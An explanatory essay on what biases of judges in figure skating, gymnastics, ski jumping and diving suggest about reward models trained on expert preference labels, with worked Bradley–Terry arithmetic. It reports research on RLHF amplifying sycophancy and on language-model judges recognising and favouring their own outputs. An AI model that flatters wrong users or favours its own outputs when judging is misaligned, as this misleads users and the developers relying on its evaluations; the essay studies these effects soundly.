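# What biases in judged sports reveal about learning rewards from subjective expert scores

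## From a judge's mark to a learned reward

In judged sports, such as figure skating, gymnastics, diving and ski jumping, a panel decides all or much of the result by marking each performance. Over several decades, the sports' federations have published many marks by individual judges. Economists and statisticians have used these records to measure expert judges' biases: whom they favour, by how much, and under what conditions.

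Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on expert scores too. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can learn to write working code by trial and error, because a computer can check whether the code runs. A computer can't check most legal advice or advertising copy this way, so developers ask qualified people to record which of two outputs is better, or how good a single output is. Each recorded judgment used as training data is called an expert preference label. Developers use many labels to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any output. They then use its scores to train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. A bias in the labels can pass into the reward model and from there into the policy. Few collections of labels include the records needed to reveal such a bias, so the long record of judging in sport is useful.

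### How a panel produces a score

Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, compared the judging of eight sports and found the same basic procedure in all of them. Each judge watches the performance live and follows written guidelines to mark the athlete's execution within a fixed range, with deductions for mistakes. The top of the range stands for a perfect performance. The organisers then combine the marks into one score, using a formula that differs between sports and is partly meant to discard or dampen outlying marks. One such formula is the trimmed mean, which averages the marks left after dropping the highest and lowest. Panels have three to nine judges, with normally five in ski jumping, seven in diving and nine in figure skating. Most judges are unpaid volunteers with other jobs.

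Judges on the same panel rarely agree exactly. To measure one judge's error, a researcher needs a control score, the best available estimate of what the performance deserved. Heiniger and Mercier use the panel's median, because one erratic or biased judge can hardly move it, and treat each judge's distance from it as that judge's error. In 133,777 marks for 19,111 dives, and in similar records from most of the other sports, judges differ most over mediocre performances and least over excellent ones, which contain fewer faults to argue about. The exception is dressage, where judges differ more as the riding gets better. Heiniger and Mercier conclude that dressage judges do not share an idea of what a good performance is.

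### How developers fit a reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. The reward model is typically a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a question and its answer.

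If the labels are ratings, the developer fits the reward model by ordinary regression, usually minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. The best prediction for any type of output is then the average rating that experts gave to outputs of that type.

If the labels are choices between two outputs, the experts never state a number, and the developer has to infer one. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of outputs A and B. The model takes the chance that a rater prefers A to be

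P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The formula also converts a winning percentage back into a score gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds and is therefore measured in log-odds. For each labelled pair, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen output 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce these penalties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

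The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. One drawback, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes in a discussion of rating formats, is that a comparison can record that A beats B but not that both are bad. The benefit is that anything a rater adds equally to both outputs cancels out.

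### Who the experts are, and how far they agree

By 2026, supplying expert labels had become an industry. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one supplier, Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match engineers with employers. The company began supplying professionals for AI training when developers kept asking for them, and was valued at $10 billion in 2025. It says some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), such platforms place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models, and a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour.

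Not all the labour is so specialised. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One worker in 凤凰网's report, a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, first wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her, at least on that project, whose model she was helping to train. In a later job, she graded conversations between a chatbot and its users on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. She started that job on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

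In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far experts agree when judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

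Before discussion, the experts agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all revised scores. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 comparisons where a researcher had strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test set, Baig and colleagues also required a difference of at least two points between the two proposals. That gave 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%, a figure that people are likely to quote but that describes the clear cases.

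TASTE is a test for AI models, not a training set, but its labels are the kind that reward models learn from. The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations of the technique, for example about how well it would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings but would do little to reduce the other two kinds of disagreement.

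### What fitting does to a judge's error

A simple model of a mark helps to separate these things:

mark = quality + severity + (bias × cue) + noise

Quality is what the output or performance deserves. Severity is the judge's constant tendency to mark everyone high or low, and in this equation it is negative for a strict judge. A cue is any feature other than quality that a judge can notice, such as an athlete's flag or an answer's confident tone, and the bias is what the judge adds for it. Noise is whatever varies from mark to mark without a pattern. Statisticians who model individual raters begin in much the same way. For example, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) subtracts each rater's severity from the underlying quality of a text. The equation assumes there is one quality to estimate. A developer makes nearly the same assumption when fitting a single reward model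 to everybody's labels, though dressage judges and the researchers in TASTE give some reason to doubt it.

Severity is the easiest part to deal with. When one rater compares two outputs, the rater's severity affects both equally and cancels out. It remains in ratings of single outputs, but does no harm if developers assign outputs to raters at random, because every type of output then gets the same mixture of strict and lenient raters, and the average severity only adds a constant. If a strict cardiologist rates all the answers about hearts, however, the reward model will learn to score those answers too low. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* describes the same problem in rankings, where a model rated by a lenient judge ends up above one rated by a strict judge.

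TASTE may show the same effect to a small degree. In most of its 92 pairs the two proposals answered different questions, so Baig and colleagues often had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another researcher's score for the second. They think this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

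Random errors in ratings cancel out when enough ratings are averaged. With choices, noisier raters pick the worse output more often, which moves the results nearer to 50% and shrinks the fitted score gaps but preserves the order of the outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method treats all human error as this kind of noise. It multiplies the score gap by a number representing how consistently people choose the better option, and uses the same number for every rater and every comparison. Errors that always point in the same direction do not fit this assumption.

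The bias remains. Suppose raters give extra credit for a confident tone, and only one of two answers sounds confident. Comparing the answers does not remove the extra credit, because only one of them received it. Averaging across raters does not remove it either if they share the bias. The reward model is trained only on the text and the label, and the label does not separate credit for tone from credit for content, so the model learns to reward a confident tone as if it were quality.

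Some arithmetic shows how much it learns. Let A and B be equally good, and let B carry the cue.

| Raters | B wins | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater leans to B by 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| One rater in nine leans to B by 1.0, the others are neutral | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| Half lean to B and half lean to A, equally strongly | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, each rater picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62.2%, and the fit turns that percentage back into a gap of 0.5. The reward model learns the full bias, and collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of it more precise. In the second row, the partial rater picks B 73.1% of the time and the other eight pick it 50% of the time, which averages to 52.6% and a gap of about 0.10. The panel of nine shrinks the bias roughly ninefold but doesn't remove it. In the third row, the leanings offset each other,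 but opposed biases still behave like extra noise. If B really were better by 1.0, and half the raters leaned towards it by 1.0 while half leaned away by 1.0, B would win 69% of the time and the reward model would learn a gap of only 0.80.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a similar case for raters under stress. If stress shifts a rater's choice by 15 percentage points and a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the learned reward gap is about 0.12. They also note that when raters resemble each other, because they share a vendor or a schedule, the average shift stays the same but the number of independent opinions falls. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the effective number is about 48. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured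 the correlation among people who label preferences, but the arithmetic suggests that a large workforce gives little protection against a shared bias.

A few experts can have outsized influence on preference data as well. In TASTE, one of the ten researchers supplied the deciding preference for 38 of the 92 pairs, so any bias of that researcher's would affect the data far more than if all ten had contributed equally. The imbalance was an unplanned result of requiring strong confidence. Baig and colleagues had other researchers check the labels. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which reduced that researcher's share from 110 of 166 pairs to 38 of 92.

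### Why a small gap matters to a policy

A gap of 0.10 appears in the labels as a split of 52.6% to 47.4%, which a developer could easily overlook. But training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores higher, rather than teaching it to reproduce that split.

Developers normally restrain this movement with a penalty for departing from the original model. An exact formula gives the ideal policy under such a penalty, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it to trace a bias through to the policy's output. A learned gap in reward multiplies the odds of the favoured output by e^(gap / penalty strength). If the original model gives two equally good answers equally often and the gap between them is 0.10, the ideal policy produces the favoured answer 73% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1. With a strength of 0.02, it does so more than 99% of the time, so one biased rater in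 nine has almost completely determined the choice. Real training stops short of the ideal, and the reward model also scores real differences in quality, which will often be larger than 0.10. But where two answers are otherwise equal, the cue determines which one is favoured, and a confident tone is easy for the policy to add. The policy may also add more of the cue than any rater ever saw, much as athletes fill their routines with whatever a scoring rule over-rewards.

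The best evidence on this step concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the original model, training increases agreement if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, which sort of answer receives the higher average reward depends only on which sort the raters favour on average, measured in log-odds. The size of the change also depends on the original model, and is small if that model almost never agrees with the false claim.

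Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then selected for reward by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is fairly direct evidence for the step from reward to policy. It is weaker evidence for the step from rater to reward, because the researchers did not have the raters' records and could not trace any particular gap to the people who gave the labels.

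### Three questions to ask of a bias

A judging bias known from sport can reach a policy only if the rater can see the cue that triggers it. A lawyer who does not know who wrote a memo cannot favour a former colleague, except by recognising the style. The reward model's input must also contain the cue or something correlated with it. If raters are harsher late in the day and nothing in the text correlates with the hour, the effect is just noise in the scores.

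The format of the label can cancel some biases. Having a single rater compare two outputs removes the effect of that rater's severity and of anything else that affects both outputs equally, but not the effect of a cue that appears in only one.

As the table above shows, how much of a bias the reward model learns depends on whether raters share it. The model learns a bias in full if every expert has it, and in proportion to one expert's share of the labels if only that expert has it. When experts have opposite biases, they mostly cancel out.

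### What sport can measure, and what it cannot

Sport helps with these questions because several experts mark the same performance, and their names are often recorded. Subtracting one judge's mark for a dive from another's cancels the dive's quality and leaves the differences in the judges' severity, biases and noise. Over hundreds of dives, the noise averages out. The constant part of what remains is the difference in severity, and any part that varies with a cue, such as the diver's nationality, is a difference in bias. The method needs more than one mark for each performance and a way to tell which judge gave each mark. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the rater's identity is not reliably available in preference data. The method also can't be applied to a comparison that has only one label.

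The same subtraction is the main limit on what we can learn from sport, because it compares judges with their own panel's median and so removes any bias they share. If one judge in nine gives a famous skater half a point too much, the median barely moves and the judge stands out by half a point. If all nine do it, the median rises by half a point and every judge appears to be exactly right. Heiniger and Mercier defend the median as a good approximation of true quality in the aggregate. Their defence holds against a single biased judge, but not against a bias shared by the whole profession. Gymnastics has better control scores, from video analysis after the competition, but even these may keep an error that the reviewers share with the judges.

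This limit matters more for reward models than for sport. Comparisons within a panel are best at finding biases on which judges differ, and pooling many raters' labels tends to dilute those biases. Such comparisons can barely detect a bias that all the judges share, and a reward model would learn that bias in full. A small measured bias in sport is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding bias in a reward model would be small. To detect a shared bias, a researcher needs variation from outside the panel, such as a random draw that gives the cue to some athletes and not others, or a second group of judges who mark the same performances without seeing the cue.

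## Favouritism towards compatriots and other in-groups

Favouritism towards one's own country is the most studied bias in sports judging. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works on the subject. Of these, 34 tested for a compatriot effect, meaning the extra marks judges give to athletes from their own country, compared with the rest of the panel. Nearly all of the 34 found one, or at least signs of one. But half did not account for how harshly each judge marks in general, which can create a false effect or hide a real one, so the best evidence comes from a smaller group of studies.

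### How researchers isolate the effect

Researchers measure favouritism towards compatriots by comparing different judges' marks for the same performance. Comparing athletes who have a compatriot on the panel with those who don't would be misleading, because in figure skating, countries with more competitors also tend to supply more judges, and those countries may have better skaters. The usual regression has the same form as the earlier equation for a mark, with shared nationality as the cue. The level of each performance is estimated from the whole panel's marks, and each judge's severity from all the marks that judge has given. The compatriot effect, β, is the amount a judge adds to a compatriot's mark.

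Suppose a French judge gives a French diver 8.5 and the other judges average 8.0. If this judge usually marks foreign divers 0.3 above the rest of the panel, only 0.2 of the 0.5-point gap is a compatriot effect.

The estimate is relative to the other judges, so a β of 0.2 could mean that judges add 0.2 for compatriots, or that they mark compatriots correctly and take 0.2 off everybody else. The estimate also assumes that the compatriot judge's presence does not change how the other judges mark, which is doubtful in some sports.

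### How large the effect is

Sports use different marking scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the within-performance standard deviation, which is roughly how much judges' marks for the same performance usually differ. An effect of 0.5 is then half the usual disagreement. Braeunig reports effects of 0.13 to 0.50 in the studies that use comparable units.

*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found favouritism towards compatriots in both ski jumping and figure skating. The skating data came from 16 events in the two seasons up to 2002. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) estimates the skating effect at 0.45 standard deviations, large enough to detect in only 20 to 25 performances.

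*Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) is a much larger replication in ski jumping. It used every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from 2010/11 to 2016/17, a total of 76,775 marks from 203 competitions according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. Among the twelve countries that appeared most often in the data, judges from all but Norway and Finland favoured their compatriots. Russian judges favoured theirs the most, by 0.22 style points on average. Judges mark in steps of half a point, so this amounts to an extra half point on a little under half of their compatriots' jumps. The usual spread of marks within a jump is only 0.3 points. The bias was larger among judges from countries with more corruption.

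In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) analysed about 106,000 marks from 21 competitions, including about 2,600 that judges gave to their own compatriots. They measured the bias relative to the error an average judge makes on a routine of the same standard, a unit close to the one used in the other sports.

| Sport | Compatriot effect | Among the top eight finalists |
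|---|---|---|
| Ski jumping, Russian judges only | about 0.7 | – |
| Figure skating, 2000–2002 | 0.45 | – |
| Men's artistic gymnastics | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Rhythmic gymnastics | 0.34 | 0.30 (uncertain) |
| Women's artistic gymnastics | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic gymnastics | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic gymnastics | none detected | none detected |
| Trampoline | none detected | none detected |

The first row describes the most partial country in its sport, so it should not be compared directly with the averages below it.

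Dressage and diving also belong on the list, although they are harder to place in the table. Sandberg (2018), in *Competing Identities*, studied dressage, where men and women compete against each other, and could therefore test the same marks for favouritism by sex and by nationality. An earlier version of the study covered 89,124 marks from top-level competitions, with five judges on each panel. On average the judges favoured neither sex, but they clearly favoured their own nationality. Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009), in *Assessing Judging Bias*, examined diving at the 2000 Olympics. Braeunig includes this study among the twelve that used regression and allowed for severity, all of which found a significant effect in at least one sport or discipline.

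These effects are small in points. For the best male gymnasts, 0.68 amounts to between 0.06 and 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, but the gaps between leading gymnasts are often smaller. Heiniger and Mercier recalculated the results of artistic gymnastics finals without the marks of compatriot judges. In finals on a single apparatus, organisers had almost entirely avoided assigning judges to compatriots, which happened in 4 of 740 performances. In all-around finals, which cover every apparatus and need many more judges, it happened in 330 of 1,990. Removing those marks changed the ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, but changed the medallists in only one.

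Individual judges also differ widely from the average. A few gymnastics judges favoured compatriots by two or three times the average judge's total error. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average effect was 0.71 for South Korean judges and −0.12 for Dutch judges. Part of this difference comes from one very partial Korean judge and two Dutch judges who were unusually hard on their compatriots. Both countries had good and bad judges, so nationality is a poor guide to how partial any one judge will be.

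Judges seem to penalise their compatriots' rivals little, if at all. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty for gymnasts ranked directly above or below a compatriot of the judge. Braeunig reports that a later analysis by Heiniger and Mercier found a penalty in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5 to 7% of the within-performance standard deviation.

### Why judges favour compatriots

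Some judges favour compatriots deliberately. In many sports, judges depend on their national federation for assignments, and Braeunig cites accounts of judges who followed orders from their federation's president. Zitzewitz found that skating and ski-jumping judges varied their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny an event received and the subjectivity of what they were marking, as one would expect if the bias were deliberate. In aerobic and artistic gymnastics, the bias is larger in finals. But seven of the studies Braeunig reviewed, including those on dressage and on the 76,775 ski-jumping marks, found no increase when more was at stake. Deliberate favouritism probably explains part of the bias in some sports, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

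Judges can also be partial without intending it. One study of Olympic skating described judges who, when hesitating between two marks, give compatriots the higher one and foreigners either one at random. This habit alone produces an advantage of about half a scoring step. Familiarity may also contribute. In experiments, gymnastics judges gave higher marks to performances they had seen before, even when the gymnast wore different clothes the second time. The psychologist who ran the experiments thought the effect would be limited in real competitions, where judges may remember having seen an athlete and correct for it.

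The third explanation is that judges and athletes from the same country have learned the same idea of good skating or jumping. They trained in the same clubs, under the same senior judges, and many judges advise athletes at home. A judge's honest opinion may therefore favour compatriots. Consistent with this, Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher found in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias* that ski-jumping judges also favour jumpers from culturally similar countries, and that younger judges favour compatriots less. Younger judges may have grown up in a more international sport, but they may also have different career incentives.

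*Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) tested this explanation by comparing figure skating with snowboarding at the 2022 Olympics. Skaters and their judges come up through national clubs and federations, while snowboarders travel and learn from each other across borders. Shared training should therefore produce a larger effect in skating. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding, and it was spread widely among the skating judges rather than concentrated in a few.

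The comparison is weaker than those figures suggest. Braeunig divided the effects by the spread of all the marks in each sport, rather than by how much judges differ on the same performance. Snowboarding marks run from 0 to 100 and vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 28. Judges gave compatriots an extra 0.36 points, which is tiny compared with 28 but less so compared with how much judges differ on the same run. In freeski halfpipe, which uses the same scale, they differ by 2.4 points on average. The two sports also appoint their judges differently, and skating is more complicated to mark, as Braeunig acknowledges. Shared taste is a plausible cause of the compatriot effect, but nobody has yet separated its contribution from those of other causes.

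### How the other judges react

Judges usually know which countries their colleagues come from, and they may adjust their own marks in response. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) summarises Zitzewitz's tests for this, which compared the marks the other judges gave the same athlete with and without a compatriot on the panel. In ski jumping, the other four judges marked very slightly lower, just enough to cancel the compatriot's bonus. In figure skating, the other judges, like the compatriot, marked higher.

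Zitzewitz interprets the skating result as evidence of vote trading, in which judges help each other's compatriots. In the best-known case, at the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge initially said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for French ice dancers, but she later withdrew the statement. Such trades can span several events, and skaters did receive higher marks when a compatriot was judging a different event, which an innocent reluctance to disagree with a colleague would not easily explain.

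In a review, Braeunig doubts that vote trading adds much, because Zitzewitz's estimate of the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, under skating's old scoring system, was only 17.8% of the within-performance standard deviation, while estimates for the compatriot judge alone are often higher. But Zitzewitz's figure is the rise in the whole panel's average, so the two aren't directly comparable. On a panel of nine, a single judge who marks 45% of a standard deviation above the others raises that average by only 5% of a standard deviation. The remaining 13% or so would have to come from the other eight judges, which agrees with Zitzewitz's view that most of the benefit comes through them. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different analyses.

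Sandberg found that dressage judges also give higher marks to riders who share a nationality with another judge on the panel. The judges could be trading favours, but Braeunig mentions more benign explanations, such as a wish to avoid standing out or a temporary team spirit on the panel.

Ski-jumping judges' favouritism towards compatriots is well established, but the claim that fellow judges cancel it out is not. Krumer and colleagues, using a much larger sample, confirmed the favouritism but found no significant reaction from the rest of the panel. They argue that earlier estimates may have confused such a reaction with home advantage. Another ski-jumping study found that judges reinforced each other's favouritism, but only at competitions without spectators.

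These reactions change what β means. If the other judges also favour the athlete, the gap between their scores and the compatriot judge's understates the athlete's total advantage, and if they compensate, the gap overstates it. Raters who discuss their scores can react in the same way, but people who label outputs without seeing each other's choices cannot.

### Counterparts among human raters

Expert assessment of people closely parallels judging in sport. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) cites evidence that applicants for research grants succeed more often if they share an affiliation with a member of the panel. A rater who compares two answers from a language model has no applicant to help or federation to please, and the answers usually carry no name. Deliberate favouritism should therefore be rarer in preference labels than in skating, except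 where raters can tell which company's model wrote an answer and care about the company.

Raters can favour answers that match their own taste even when they do not know who wrote them, because the cues are in the text. A lawyer trained in England may prefer an answer that reasons from precedents, while one trained in Germany may prefer an answer that starts from the statute. Therapists from different schools will disagree about good advice to an anxious patient, and economists about the effects of a minimum wage. The reward model receives the same text, so it can learn the raters' preferences for a dialect, a doctrine or a way of arguing.

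Raters' backgrounds can affect how they label offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues compared Americans' ratings of online posts with their political and racial attitudes. More conservative raters, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The second result is especially relevant because dialect is part of how a post is written, not what it claims. Preference labelling is a different task from rating toxicity, but it leaves at least as much room for taste.

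Evidence from finished models is less direct. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different social groups. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people than models without that training. The difference could have come from the raters, the instructions they received or other training data. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know who gave which label.

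As with any cue, comparing two answers cancels such a preference only if both answers contain the cue, for example because both come from the same legal tradition.

### AI judges and their own model family

Developers also use language models as judges, because they are much cheaper than experts. The closest equivalent to a compatriot is then an output from the judge model itself or from another model in its family.

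*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested whether AI judges favoured their own answers more than human raters did, much as studies of sport compare a judge's scores with those of the rest of the panel. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the humans gave it, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. The data were limited, and Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that AI judges favour their own answers.

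A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and of people with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with the ability to recognise them. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though a model might also prefer the kind of text it tends to write, as a judge prefers the style taught at home. All of these models are old, so the effects may differ in size in current ones.

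Removing the author's name does little to prevent favouritism if the judge can recognise the style. Comparing only outputs from one model would work better. In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, the same language model wrote every proposal, so a judge from that model's family would have had little reason to favour one proposal over another because of its author. But this does not help a developer who wants to compare different models.

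An AI judge may also supply every label in a dataset, so all the labels share its bias. If the policy comes from the same model family as the judge, the reward will favour the policy's existing habits, including its faults. Using judges from several families should help, though less if those families learned the same style from training on each other's outputs.

### When a mixed pool cancels the bias

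Suppose two equally good answers follow different schools, A and B, and every rater favours the answer from their own school by 0.5 in log-odds. The table shows the score gap that the reward model learns, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model. The last column shows how often the ideal policy would then produce the B answer, if it originally produced both equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1.

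| Raters from school B | B wins | Learned gap in favour of B | Policy produces B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 54.9% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 90% | 59.8% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 100% | 62.2% | 0.50 | 99% |

The bias cancels when raters come equally from both schools, but otherwise a gap remains, roughly proportional to the majority's lead, and the policy amplifies it. When 70% of raters come from school B, the B answer wins only 55% of the comparisons, but the ideal policy produces it 88% of the time. Giving the minority school 30% of the raters rather than none makes the labels much less biased against it, but makes little difference to what users see.

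The number of labels from each group has to be balanced within each kind of question. A company might employ equal numbers of English and German lawyers but sensibly send each group the questions about its own country, so that each kind of question has raters from only one background. This is fine if English questions call for English answers, but the reward would also reflect each group's irrelevant habits.

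A school with no raters is like an athlete with no compatriot among the judges. If a pool of raters is divided equally among four schools, and each rater favours their own school by 1.0 and is otherwise neutral, the biases cancel in comparisons between those four schools. But an answer from a fifth school loses 56% of its comparisons with equally good answers from the four, and the trained reward model scores it 0.23 lower.

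Sports federations' rules provide much of this balance. In freeski halfpipe, for example, every judge on a panel must represent a different country, so at most one can favour a given athlete as a compatriot. A labelling company that recruits from one country, one profession or a few universities can end up with raters whose shared background leads them all to favour the same kind of answer. Comparing these raters with each other could not reveal the bias, because they all have it.

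A mixed panel in sport may also make individual judges more impartial, a benefit labelling companies cannot count on. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, a study of international cricket, found that umpires from the home country were less biased when they worked beside a neutral colleague, and attributes this to social pressure to be impartial in front of that colleague. Assessment by monitors the umpires could not see did not reduce the bias. A rater working alone at home has no such colleague, so a mixed pool can balance raters' preferences without making any of them more impartial.

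## Reputation and expectation

Researchers can measure favouritism towards compatriots by comparing scores within a panel, because the judges come from different countries. Judges rarely differ in this way in what they know about an athlete's reputation. Every judge at a world championship knows who won the last one, so any extra credit for the champion probably comes from the whole panel, and comparing the judges' scores would not reveal it.

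Competition results alone cannot show whether reputation sways judges, because most famous athletes became famous by being good. Waguespack and Salomon therefore compared sports. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, they found that some countries kept winning Olympic medals even in events without subjective judging, but that winners kept winning far more often in sports with more subjective outcomes. They attribute the difference to reputation. But figure skating, the most subjective of their examples, also needs ice rinks, choreographers and years of expensive coaching, and a country that has these will probably keep producing good skaters.

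Not every field study finds an advantage for stars. *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* covers 250 possible offensive fouls. Referees called a foul in 15.4% of the 39 incidents where the attacker's reputation was much bigger than the defender's, and in 20.0% of the 15 where the defender's was much bigger. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few incidents the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

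### Experiments that hold the performance fixed

An experiment can separate reputation from skill by showing the same performance to judges with different expectations. Findlay did this for figure skating in a master's thesis, *The name game*, which led to a 2004 article with the psychologist Diane Ste-Marie. Judges watched short programmes by fourteen female skaters who were known to some judges but not others. The judges gave the usual marks for technical merit and artistic impression, and also identified each element and the deductions it called for.

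The skaters placed higher on average with judges who knew them (t = 2.43, p < 0.05). Judges who knew a skater gave her higher marks for both technical merit and artistic impression. But they did not deduct significantly less for errors, and they were no better or worse at identifying the elements, so they apparently saw the same programme and valued it more. With only fourteen skaters, a small difference in deductions could have gone unnoticed. Familiarity itself, rather than an expectation that the skater would be good, may also account for part of the effect.

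In team gymnastics, the order of performance shapes what judges expect. *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (Sports Illustrated, 1984), a profile of the researcher John Scheer, explains that coaches traditionally send out their weakest gymnast first and their best last, and that judges are used to this. At a college meet in 1973, Scheer arranged two versions of the competition, swapping each team's first and fourth gymnasts between them. *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Tran, 2004) reports that nationally certified judges gave a significant advantage to whoever performed fourth.

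In *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, Plessner (1999) had 48 judges score videotaped routines from a men's team competition. The same routines appeared either first or fifth in a team's line-up. Position affected the marks significantly, depending on how difficult the routine was to judge. The effect came partly from rules of thumb that judges used to reach a mark and partly from how they perceived single elements. Expectation therefore changed what the judges thought they had seen as well as the marks they gave, whereas in skating it seems to have changed only the marks.

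A competing explanation is that judges hold back their highest marks early on in case somebody better follows, which would favour late gymnasts even if nobody expected them to be good. Fasold (2015), in *A theory based intervention*, considers such calibration a simpler account of Plessner's result. It fits the overall marks well, but it fits less well with the judges' different perceptions of single elements, since saving high marks for later gives a judge no reason to see errors that didn't happen.

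### Judges who have seen an earlier attempt

A judge can also form an expectation from a single earlier attempt, such as a warm-up. Ste-Marie (1989), in *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics*, tested 24 Canadian judges, half with one to three years of experience and half with more than ten. They watched short clips of single moves and said whether each contained an error of form. About two minutes later they judged a second series. Some clips were repeats, some were new, and some showed the same gymnast and move as an earlier clip but differed in whether there was an error.

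| Move in the second series | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 78.7% |
| Not seen before | 75.4% |
| Seen before with the opposite outcome | 72.1% |

The gap of 6.6 points between repeated and changed moves was significant, although neither group differed significantly from the new moves. The experienced judges were better at spotting errors, but the earlier viewing influenced them just as much. It could also make judges harsher. Those who had seen an error the first time were more likely to mistakenly see one the second time, so a mistake in the warm-up could lower a gymnast's score for a clean routine.

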